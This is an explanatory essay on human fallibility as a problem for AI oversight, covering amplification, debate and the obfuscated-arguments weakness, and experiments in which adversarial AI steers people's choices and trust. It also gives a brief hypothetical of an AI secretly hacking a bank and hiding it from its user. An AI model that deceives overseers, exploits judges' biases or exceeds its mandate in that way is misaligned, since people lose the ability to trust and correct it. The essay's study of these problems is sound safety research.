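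A commenter guessed that the answer depends on the kind of error. Someone with good habits of thought will probably correct a wrong opinion, because they keep looking for mistakes, but someone with bad habits may not. The commenter was fairly optimistic about a system that tries to work out values in roughly the way people do, provided its builders are careful. Dai doubted that they would be, because by his generous estimate the equivalent of three people worldwide were working full time on these questions in connection with AI.

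Another commenter, davidad, thought many researchers regard such distortions as unfortunate but acceptable, because humanity survives, and he agreed that they are catastrophic only if they become permanent. He read Christiano as saying that corrigibility helps prevent this, whereas an AI that tries to learn the right values might permanently lock in its best guess. Dai replied that an overseer who dislikes counterarguments can make a mistake permanent even with a perfectly corrigible AI. If an AI had instead learned that person's values explicitly, someone could inspect them and notice the dislike. This is a good reply if people can read what the AI has learned and the person reading it doesn't also dislike counterarguments.

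In a further reply, one writer asked whether a series of changes, each of which looks reasonable to people at the time, could end somewhere terrible. The writer proposed giving much less weight to the opinions of people at the end if they could no longer survive as hunter-gatherers and rebuild civilisation, on the grounds that something has broken them. People who spend their lives with an electrode stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains would fail this test. But a disciplined fanatic might pass it, and a simulated philosopher who has lived for centuries without a body might fail it and still be wise.

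*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* takes the more hopeful view that an AI built to learn human values will converge on them if it starts close enough. It defines the target as the decisions people would agree with if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Even an AI that was excellent at reaching this target would have to decide what counts as thinking clearly, and people whose values have drifted will usually believe they are thinking clearly.

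## In what sense are humans unsafe components?

In late 2018, Dai proposed treating mistaken philosophy, sudden power and centuries of solitude as one kind of danger, one that AI safety researchers already had terms for. A machine-learning system can pass its tests and then fail when its surroundings change or when someone picks an input to fool it. Dai thought people fail in similar ways. A human safety problem, in this sense, is a failure of human judgement or values that resembles a known safety problem in AI systems.

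### A badly designed AI

The comparison came up in the discussion of Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. One participant had argued that a well-motivated AI doesn't need to understand perfectly which actions are drastic or irreversible, as long as it can predict which ones a person would find crazy and gets approval first, much as an employee knows what to check with a manager.

Dai answered that the manager may not be safe to ask. In a comment preserved on Issawiki, he described a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands". He said its code is tangled and full of security holes, it has no idea what its ultimate goals are and is confused even about its provisional ones, and it is safe only in the sense of having passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. If a far more powerful AI asks such a system about whatever action the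 AI is considering, the question itself may do damage, and the answer may be worthless.

The participant replied that people could gradually expand what the AI does and deliberate for a long time before approving anything with a large effect. That helps if people recognise which questions call for caution, and much of the later argument was about whether they do.

Dai developed the comparison in two posts, dated 13 and 16 December 2018 on the "Human-AI Safety" page of GreaterWrong, a site that republishes forum posts. The earlier one, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, first advises designers against assuming that humans are safe and then trying to prove by induction that increasingly powerful AI systems stay safe as humans train them and work with them. Cotra's argument for iterated amplification has this form. Dai also thought designers should ask whether their approach makes human failings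 worse than another approach would. The later post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, applies the comparison to the ways AI could corrupt people's values.

### How the comparison works

Distribution shift is the simplest part. In Issawiki's example, a cleaning robot trained in a factory may behave dangerously in an office. People form their values in families, schools and workplaces, and their instincts are even older. Dai worried that AI could hand people new powers, or place them in unfamiliar circumstances, faster than they could mature morally. Their values might then no longer apply, or might give "essentially random answers".

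An adversarial example is an input found or built to make a judge give a wrong answer. In a well-known demonstration, a change too small to see makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Dai's human equivalent is an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong. He also suggested that many ineffective charities may be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that estimates how much our actions help others. Such charities can arise without bad intentions. If charities try many appeals and keep the ones that raise the most money, they select for whatever moves donors, which may have little to do with how many people the money helps.

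Unclear objectives are arguably a worse problem in people than in machines. An engineer can read the score a machine is supposed to maximise, but nobody can look up what a person ultimately wants, and the person often doesn't know either. The donor in the charity case has no settled value for *w*, the weight of a future person's life, and may not know whether a correct value exists.

The comparison also applies to testing. Suppose someone has made 1,000 decisions in ordinary life without a serious error. If *p* is the chance of a serious error on each decision, the chance of making none in 1,000 decisions is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. An examiner could therefore be fairly confident that the person's error rate is below 0.3%, but only for decisions like those 1,000. The examiner would learn almost nothing from the record about how the person would decide the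 future of a galaxy.

A table on Issawiki, described there as speculative, adds some looser pairs. It matches reward hacking, in which a machine gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, with drug addiction. It also matches misalignment with the principal-agent problem, in which an agent, such as an employee, has different interests from the person they act for. The second pair fits Dai's idea less well because it describes a relationship between two people, while he was concerned with what can go wrong inside the one person whose judgement everyone else relies on.

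### Rare bugs or a small safe region?

One commenter pointed out that people had long discussed addictive technologies, the corruption of values and the difficulties of idealised reflection. They had also asked whether humans can play their part safely in Christiano's scheme. But they mostly hadn't described these issues as machine-learning safety problems in humans. The commenter thought this description could be productive because researchers could check which known AI failures also apply to people.

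Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, by the standard of what they would endorse under better conditions, and asked what the comparison added beyond that. Dai replied that it had changed his estimate of how common the bad inputs are. He used to think that people have something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases. He now thought that people "probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour. On this view, humans warrant much more distrust, and the problem looks much harder to solve or avoid.

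Invented numbers show the difference this would make to the charity tree, with its 1,111 consultations. If the person goes badly wrong on one question in 10,000, the chance that the tree contains at least one such error is 1 − 0.9999^1111, or about 10.5%. Suppose instead that 5% of the questions fall outside the region where the person's judgement works, and that half the answers there are bad. The tree would then contain about 28 bad answers. Engineers can look for rare bugs and fix them one at a time, but if the safe region is small, they need to know where its edge is and keep every question inside it.

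Dai estimated the size of the region without measuring it, reasoning that a human is partly a collection of learned modules, "designed" with little foresight, and so should be expected to fail as other learned systems do. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the size of the region depends on how closely the modules resemble today's machines, which the comparison alone can't establish.

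Christiano also doubted that the comparison helps find solutions, because the problem and its available remedies seemed quite different from those for security holes in machine learning. He seems right about the most common remedy, which is to generate a million altered images, attach the correct label to each and retrain the classifier. Engineers can't put a million misleading arguments to a person, erase the person's memory after each one, or supply the correct value of *w*. Dai's revised estimate could be right even if machine learning offers no remedy.

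### Why did so few people respond?

Dai was surprised that he seemed to be the first to publicise such an obvious parallel. He thought it showed that aligning AI with its users is far from enough to make humans and AI safe together. People who work on machine-learning safety had mostly responded with silence when he raised it with them.

Shah offered ordinary explanations: researchers are busy, papers on this subject felt harder to publish, and people who agree with a post usually don't comment. He guessed that most researchers would say in private that the problem was plausible enough to deserve thought. In conversation, he had been applying the idea of distribution shift to human values since about May 2018. He added that anyone who hopes to improve safety in step with AI's capabilities can leave this problem for later. Dai thought such people should at least acknowledge that the problem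 exists and that somebody will have to solve it, and Shah agreed.

Christiano called his disagreement with Dai mild and quantitative. He agreed that deliberating correctly is hard, and much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he weighed importance and tractability differently from Dai, and thought he was better placed to work on intent alignment. Another researcher replied that such failures of judgement were a special case of "corrupt states", which their own theory already included, though much work remained.

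Early in 2019, a survey of reasons to work on AI safety listed the human safety problem separately from the danger of people misusing AI. One commenter explained that misuse suggests people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, whereas the human safety problem is that perhaps everyone would be careless or malevolent if given enough power and a weird enough situation. Dai preferred to use "human safety problem" for both. The survey's author, who had drawn mainly on Dai's ideas for this item, later stopped thinking of it as an AI safety problem.

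### Can people notice when they are out of their depth?

Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick value judgements to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their own knowledge, which should often let them recognize an adversarial example. An image classifier that mislabels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon has no comparable way to check its answer.

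Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with. But he expected it to be wrong very often in the short and medium run, and thought that perhaps only a small fraction of people reason well enough to ever reach them. He also saw a safeguard in the confusion people feel when instinct and reasoning disagree, which acts as a check on both.

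This safeguard can fail when instinct and reasoning are wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. It can also fail when someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Even people who notice that they are confused about their values may not know which choice is safe. Dai thought the safeguard often works against manipulation by other humans, though he suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where it failed. He doubted that it would work against a much more powerful search for persuasive arguments.

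The economist who gives future people no weight shows how both checks can fail together. Her instincts respond to children she can see, and her moral view is that only people alive today matter. The two don't conflict over the malaria charity, so she never feels the confusion that might make her reconsider.

Shah agreed that, on balance, persuasive wrong arguments probably exist. But he argued that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the one humans evolved in, whereas adversarial examples show machines failing very close to their training data. The altered panda image, for example, is almost identical to panda images that the classifier gets right. People mostly don't make the absurd everyday mistakes that such a weakness would cause.

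This is a strong objection to treating the two cases as alike, but people do sometimes fail in familiar situations. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a disease puzzle, changing the wording shifted their choices, and encouraging them to reflect didn't help. Explicit reasoning has also succeeded in new environments largely in subjects where bad results expose mistakes, as when a badly engineered bridge falls down. Someone with the wrong value of *w* gets no comparable correction.

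Dai asked whether anyone had tried to protect machines by having very different systems check each other. Shah knew of related work in which researchers had trained separate systems to detect altered images. Methods that compare a new image with stored ones also tended to be more robust than deep learning. But an image that fools one deep-learning system often fools others with a different design, so combining several of them mostly doesn't help. If an argument that fools one person often fools others too, a panel of human advisers offers less protection than its size suggests, and a panel of copies of one person offers even less.

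### Can values be wrong by their own standard?

A commenter raised a more basic problem by asking how a person's values can give a wrong answer if those values are themselves the standard. An image classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong because the animal is a panda. A person's values have no such outside fact to match unless there is an objective morality, and in that case AI should presumably follow that morality rather than the person.

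Dai admitted that he had no formal account. His intuition was that our values make sense only in a small range of possible situations and behave randomly outside it. It didn't seem right to him to call the random part someone's real values and have an AI maximise it.

The commenter questioned whether randomness is a fault. An arbitrary value is one held for no further reason, as is anything we value for its own sake. The commenter also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Learning more might produce a preference, but only by changing the commenter's beliefs about them.

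Dai answered that a value someone learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, is still less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He thought values that come from random extrapolation are more like the one caused by the cosmic ray. We could use philosophical reasoning to look for a right way to extend the sensible part of our values, or to determine whether an objective morality exists.

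He accepted part of the point about indifference. Our values seem to apply to our mental picture of a situation rather than to the situation itself, so we can't evaluate a situation we can't picture at all. But this creates another weakness, because something could fool the processes that build the picture. For example, an ineffective charity can exploit a donor with good values this way.

Another participant argued that if our values go wrong in some situations and we could never identify this, nobody can solve the problem. But if we can identify those situations, as people do when they call their own use of social media an addiction, the participant said that our complete values were never wrong, and that an AI that models us accurately will be immune too.

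The dilemma leaves out the time it can take people to recognise a mistake. Someone may recognise an addiction after ten years, or see the flaw in an argument only after acting on it irreversibly. A judgement can therefore be wrong by a person's own standard if they would reject it given more time or better conditions. This definition doesn't require an objective morality, but it does require some agreement about which conditions are better, which is easy to reach for a glimpse of an animal and very hard for *w*.

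### What altered images do to people

Experimenters have used this kind of standard to study human vision. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), an altered image counts as fooling someone if their answer differs from the one people gave for the original. The researchers assume the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. They point out that if an adversarial example had to make a machine disagree with humans, none could exist for humans.

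Because they couldn't inspect a brain to see which changes would fool it, they altered each image to fool ten neural networks at once and hoped the effect would carry over to people. They had first added a stage that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people then sorted each image into one of two classes, such as cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, or broccoli or cabbages. Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns.

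Elsayed and colleagues also turned the same alterations upside down before adding them to the images. This degraded the images about as much but had almost no effect on the networks' answers. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the altered images than on those with upside-down alterations. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane, altered so that a network would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted class more often than chance.

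With no time limit, people generally weren't fooled. In the aeroplane test, the effect was also statistically significant among quick answers but not among slow ones. These results favour Shah, since they suggest that further processing corrects the first impression. Elsayed and colleagues give another possible explanation, that people with plenty of time are just as vulnerable, but to different images from the ones that fool these networks.

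In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph, for example of an omelette. They had altered one version to make a network lean towards "cat" and the other to make it lean towards another class, such as "truck". People chose which version looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

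The 389 participants in this experiment leaned in the same direction as the network. When no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, they made the matching choice 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the alterations did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with larger alterations. But when people only had to name what was in a single picture, they made relatively few mistakes, even with the largest alterations in this set.

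The experiment therefore found a real but weak influence that appears when nothing else in the picture favours either answer. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on each person could still be reliable across a population. If a million people faced an evenly balanced choice, a shift of two percentage points would change the answers of 20,000 of them. But the researchers tested only whether a picture looks like an object, and they leave open whether such alterations could make a politician look more trustworthy, which would be closer to a judgement of value.

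Evidence from more obviously artificial images is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often predict how a machine will label images designed to fool it, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people agreed with machines only weakly, and at close to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and answer options. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. People who can predict a machine's mistake also don't necessarily make it themselves.

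### An adversary that learns from people

Experiments on choice come closer to the manipulation that Dai feared. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained AI adversaries to steer people's choices in simple games. Training an adversary against humans would take far too long, so the researchers first trained a neural network to predict how people play under ordinary conditions. They then trained the adversary against this network and tested it on new people.

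In one game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and sometimes saw a smiley face worth one cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one of the squares. Before each choice, it decided which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. The 157 participants chose the adversary's target 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% that might be expected.

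The adversary did this without giving any false signals. It tended to place the target's rewards where the player was likely to find them, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to look there. If a player habitually returned to the target after one unrewarded try at the other square, the adversary put a reward behind the other square just as the player left it. This tactic works only if the adversary can predict the player's habits. When the researchers set the adversary trained on human data against a standard learning algorithm, it achieved 55.2%, while an adversary trained against that algorithm achieved 73.4%.

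A later analysis, *Attractor Inversion*, fitted very small neural networks to people's behaviour to see what such adversaries exploit. It found that the adversaries change only part of people's behaviour. In the game with two squares, the significant changes were confined to the part of the model that describes responses to unrewarded choices. This looks more like a specific weakness than like Dai's picture of bad behaviour on all sides, although such a simple game gives other weaknesses little chance to appear.

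Another of Dezfouli and colleagues' games tested self-control. In 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it had no access to people's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the last game, which involved trust, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any amount with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than random repayments would have. The researchers trained another adversary to make both sides' earnings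 equal, and it reduced the gap between them. The same method can therefore produce fair or exploitative outcomes, depending on the goal its designers choose.

### From images and games to values

None of these experiments shows anyone's values changing. Nobody cares deeply about the left square, and people who preferred it were responding sensibly to the rewards they saw. They went wrong because the adversary controlled those rewards. This is still relevant to amplification, because the person at the top of the charity tree also sees only what the copies below report. A selection of true reports could change that person's estimate of *w*, just as a selection of genuine rewards changed the players' choices.

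*When AI Persuades* (2026) studied an attack closer to argument, in which the attacker leaves an AI's calculations alone and changes only the explanation that accompanies its advice. This was enough to make people misplace their trust. Their trust in each task depended mainly on the explanation they were given for it, and earlier tasks had little effect. The study measured whether people trust advice, though, and not whether their values change.

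The philosophers' answers to trolley problems are better evidence about values, because the philosophers were judging what is right. Some of their answers changed with the order of two cases, even though nobody had searched for the most effective order. A system that could try thousands of orders and wordings on an accurate model of one person would probably be more effective at changing that person's answers. Iterated amplification produces such a model as a by-product, since it trains a network to imitate its human. But no experiment described here has run that search on moral questions, so how much more effective it would be is a guess.

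An experiment on values would also need a way to recognise success. Elsayed and colleagues could judge success by what people see when they take their time, but they note that fooling people with no time limit would require a better standard than human labels. Research on moral judgement has this problem from the start. If a carefully chosen series of arguments moves someone's *w* from 0.1 to 0.6, the experimenters can measure the change, but they can't tell from it whether they have corrupted the person's values or taught them something.

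## Can an amplification scheme protect its humans from misleading inputs?

In October 2016, two years before Dai compared people to badly designed AI, Christiano proposed two additions to amplification to handle inputs that its humans might judge badly. Reliability amplification combines several answers to the same question, so that an occasional bad answer does little harm. Security amplification splits a dangerous input so that no one person sees enough of it to be misled. He needed both because colleagues probably won't repeat the mistakes of someone having a bad day, but a misleading argument may fool everyone who reads it.

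### Combining several answers

Large trees need extremely reliable people. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in every million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The ten-level tree that cousin_it described has about a billion working days, so it would include about 1,100 days like this. Christiano hoped to build groups that go wrong in this way on only one day in a billion, which would reduce the number of such days in the tree to about one.

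His method takes three agents, who talk and then each propose an action. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Suppose each agent has a small, independent chance *p* of being malicious. The chance that at least two are malicious is about 3*p*², which is negligible if *p* is one in a million. The chance that exactly one is malicious is about 3*p*. If the two honest agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the group adopts the bad one a third of the time, so its risk is *p*, the same as for one agent. If the honest agents recognise bad proposals well enough that the group adopts them only a tenth of the time, the risk falls to 0.3*p*, and repeating the procedure can lower it further.

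This works only if the malicious agent is not much cleverer than the others, because a much cleverer one could steer them towards a failure they can't foresee. The honest agents must also be able to agree on an answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among them at random. If the agents with good answers can't recognise each other's as good, no vote can bring the risk below 1%. Agreement is harder still for plans with many steps, because adopting one agent's first move may commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands.

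Discussion also takes time away from thinking, so each gain in reliability costs some ability. Suppose a round of ordinary amplification raises ability by *a* and multiplies the failure rate by *r*, while a round of reliability amplification lowers ability by *b* and divides the failure rate by *s*. Alternating them can improve both ability and reliability if

*a* / log *r* > *b* / log *s*.

For example, let *a* be 3, *r* be 10 and *b* be 1. If *s* is also 10, one round of each leaves the system 2 units more able and just as reliable. If *s* is only 2, undoing the extra failures takes about 3.3 rounds, and the system loses more ability in those rounds than it gained. Christiano thought a version of this condition was plausible but far from certain.

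### What voting can't remove

Voting reduces errors that different judges make on different questions. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions and each errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when two or three of them err, which happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If the judges instead share a philosophical error that makes them all wrong on the same tenth of the questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more judges who share the error doesn't help. A real panel probably falls in between. If all the judges are wrong on the same 4% of questions and each makes independent mistakes on another 6%, three judges reach a wrong majority about 5% of the time, and even a huge panel can't get below 4%.

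Majority voting raises the error rate on questions that each judge is more likely to get wrong than right. If each of three judges independently errs 60% of the time on a question, their majority errs about 65% of the time.

Three copies of the economist who gives future people no weight would all agree that *w* = 0, and an observer might mistake their agreement for strong confirmation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the broader point that existing methods for overseeing hard tasks have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The person at the root of the charity tree might read five replies in favour of the malaria charity without learning that all five depend on the same intuition.

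### Splitting the input

Christiano defined an attack as a series of messages that makes a cooperative person stop cooperating. He saw that voting would not protect against attacks, because ten copies of him would all fail if they read the same persuasive bad argument. He wanted the group to evaluate the argument without any one person reading it.

Christiano's method, meta-execution, lets people work with labels that stand for parts of the input. Someone might answer "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and ask other people about the contents of the brackets, instead of reading an argument and deciding whether it is convincing. Christiano's simplest example is a person who fails whenever he sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If one copy of him sees a single word and another sees only how the words relate, the group may be able to work out the meaning without anyone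 seeing the phrase.

He based his hopes on a rough measure of complexity. Let *μ*(*Q*) be the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up a question at random produces *Q*. The complexity of *Q* is then

*k*(*Q*) = −log₂ *μ*(*Q*).

Common questions are simple compared with elaborate manipulation. Suppose every question above some level of complexity can be split into simpler ones, and the simplest attack that works on one person is above that level. A group of people can then receive an input that would corrupt any one of them, while each member sees only safe pieces. If engineers repeat the process with groups in place of individuals, the simplest successful attack should become more complex each time.

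Pieces can be simpler than the original question because each could have come from many different questions. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Christiano calculated that if every question has 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about five bits of information, so it could have come from any of 32 equally likely questions. He expected to need a better definition of complexity.

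People could also search for attacks directly. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce about two million. Christiano thought that people making a little effort to write dangerous questions would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as people writing at random. He therefore considered it feasible to test whether 100 million (10^8) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 questions would contain none, but not that 10^30 would.

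The search would find questions that make people visibly stop cooperating, but it would miss the economist's error because she answers calmly and in good faith. Security amplification can therefore remove some opportunities for manipulation, but it depends on people's sincere answers to the simplest questions being good enough.

Christiano discussed two cases that come close to this limit. In one, a bad argument might convince people when they read it, again when they examine an abstract record of how they evaluated it, and again when they examine a record of that examination. Splitting the argument into parts would never expose the flaw. But Christiano wasn't sure that such an argument should count as misleading, since people would accept it for reasons they endorse at every level. This reply is fair if human standards are the final test, but Dai doubts those standards.

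The other case is an intuition that nobody can break down further. Someone considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture might panic and give an irrational answer. The group can ask the question in other ways and compare the replies. If the person gives the same answer every time, Christiano again found it unclear why this should count as a vulnerability. The value of *w* may depend on this kind of intuition. He later said he still found the general approach plausible, but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

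### Tiny questions or the whole picture?

William Saunders, a participant in the 2018 discussions, pointed out that people were confusing two versions of the scheme. In what he called high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of a request as they can. In low-bandwidth oversight, the person may see only inputs from a limited set. Christiano's range of 10^8 to 10^30 inputs corresponds to phrases of about two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

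If the set of possible inputs is small enough, someone could record the person's response to each one in a lookup table and then use the table in place of the person. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a vast number of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai explained that the tables would leave out knowledge people can't put into words. A skilled translator knows far more about French than they can explain, and can use this knowledge only by reading whole sentences. If each person sees only a word or two, the system loses most of it. Dai thought that being helpful depends on the same kind of knowledge. To help someone properly, a helper has to imagine what they are like, work out what they probably mean, respect their values and keep them in control. People can't fully explain how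 they do this, so a system built from tiny questions would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice when a request was ambiguous.

Philosophical reasoning may fail in the same way. An argument about *w* might use "person" in one premise to mean someone who already exists and in another to mean someone who might exist. Each step would look valid to the copy who checks it. A reader who sees the whole argument may sense that something is wrong before being able to say what, and this confusion is the safeguard Dai values in human reasoning. The tree could catch the mistake only if somebody thought to ask whether the word keeps its meaning.

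Christiano accepted that the system would lose some abilities, because it would replace the original human with an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. After enough rounds, this overseer might know no French and could only suggest a dictionary. Christiano hoped that enough of these overseers working together could still become very capable by learning from outside sources, including human experts. Dai replied that this moves the problem to the experts, because showing them large pieces of input risks corrupting them, while limiting them to small pieces prevents them from using their expertise.

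Dai and Christiano were also using "corrigible" differently, as Dai later acknowledged in a note on his post. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not realising that the user would object. Christiano saw this as a lack of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to stop it. He wanted the simple starting system to avoid that sort of deception reliably and to learn about its users later. This answers the objection that tiny questions make corrigibility impossible, but leaves open how much harm a well-meaning but overly literal AI might do while it is still learning.

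Dai also worried that philosophical progress might suffer if human metaphilosophy depends on changes in the brain that nobody can describe, because the AI might then be worse than people at improving its own methods. Christiano replied that the AI could admit ignorance or leave such questions to another process. Dai answered that the AI would need enough metaphilosophical competence to know when to do either, or the user would need enough to overrule it. Christiano granted that recognising one's own mistakes can be hard, but saw no reason to expect a simple systematic error such as overconfidence.

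An error shared by a whole field would be especially hard to correct. Dai asked what would happen if linguistics were wrong about some concept and every human in the system had learned the mistake. Another participant agreed that running the system several times with random variations wouldn't help, but thought the system might recover if a customer sent back a bad translation. Dai doubted that it could trace the mistake through such an enormous tree.

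Saunders also concluded that under low-bandwidth oversight, the AI would no longer learn to reason from humans in the ordinary sense. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, then give the AI a method built from tiny steps. They would need to understand metaphilosophy well enough to carry it out with lookup tables. This would turn iterated amplification from what Dai called a black-box approach into something close to a white-box one, and it would lose its main attraction, which is that nobody needs a theory of philosophy before starting. Christiano seems to have partly accepted this. He thought there was about a 50% chance that amplification, if it works, will use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand, and that such a core would look like a solution to metaphilosophy.

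High-bandwidth oversight keeps the tacit knowledge but leaves people open to manipulation, and one corrupted copy can corrupt others. Saunders still saw a use for it in limited tasks over a limited time, while people prepare something safer. For a question like *w*, high-bandwidth oversight seems the more promising version, because a person who sees the whole argument can at least notice that something is wrong.

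### Debate and arguments too long to check

Christiano used a game inspired by Irving's work to test whether tiny questions can convey a larger picture. Two people argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends this by describing the lines that form an ear. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which a judge is allowed to look at. After three rounds, Christiano thought an honest player could win quite easily.

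Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a version of this for AI in 2018, called debate. Two AI systems defend different answers and a human judges between them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the general aim of such methods as reducing hard problems to easier ones where people can rely on human judgement. A debate can follow just the disputed branch of a tree, so in the charity tree the judge might examine one question at each level instead of all 1,111.

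In 2020, Barnes described a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard claims. The opponent may know that one of them is false but be unable to find it. If there are 1,000 claims and the opponent has to challenge one at random, the chance of picking the false one is 0.1%. The judge then sees a debater who objects to the conclusion but can't say what is wrong with the argument.

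In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, splits the problem into claims, and its opponent, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability. The prover must then choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example above, the estimator could give every claim a probability of 99.9%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is then only about 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw.

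An honest estimator can defeat any incorrect argument from a dishonest prover. An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that very small changes in the estimates don't overturn it. The method addresses flaws that a debater has hidden in a long argument, but it still relies on the human to judge the simple claims at the end. A dispute over *w* may end in an intuition, which a judge can't look up like the colour of a pixel.

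### Do people judge debates well?

In *Confirmation Bias*, a study that did not use debate, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that checking an AI's answer can strengthen a mistaken belief. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw answers from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes checking each answer online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to look up.

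Participants with suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without were right 74%. Accepting every answer from the model would have worked just as well. Participants became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. The model is now old and the method was simple, but an overseer who reads helpers' reports could make the same mistake.

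Debate did better in an experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, and participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI argued for one answer and the participant could question it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

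Debate can therefore correct some mistaken beliefs people bring to it, though many participants were still wrong afterwards. Carro and colleagues also reanalysed the data as if groups had voted. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Panels of AI judges are more like HCH, because a panel can consist of copies of one model. Increasing such panels from three to seven judges did not significantly improve their accuracy. In three-judge panels of copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one 17.7% of the time. When the judges were different models, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, and discussion significantly improved the accuracy of seven-judge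 panels. The researchers had planted the judges' starting beliefs, and AI models are not people, but the results give some reason not to treat discussion among copies as a substitute for outside criticism.

Style can also influence judges when the evidence stays the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to gain an advantage. These techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any single technique, and Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict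 of at least one AI judge. The result is therefore less typical of ordinary debates, but more relevant to systems that learn to use whichever techniques win debates.

The advantage may also shrink as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

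All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether an argument had corrected a mistake or was merely persuasive. The results support using debate to determine the cost of mosquito nets much more than they support using it to determine *w*.

### Allowing for errors that nobody can locate

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving (2025) ask how a debate could reach safe conclusions despite some systematic human errors, rather than trying to correct them all. They assume that the human answers at most a fraction *ε* of questions incorrectly, without assuming that anyone knows which. One debater, Alice, tries to prove a statement, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human's answers with his own on up to a fraction *ε* of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can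 win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of replacements.

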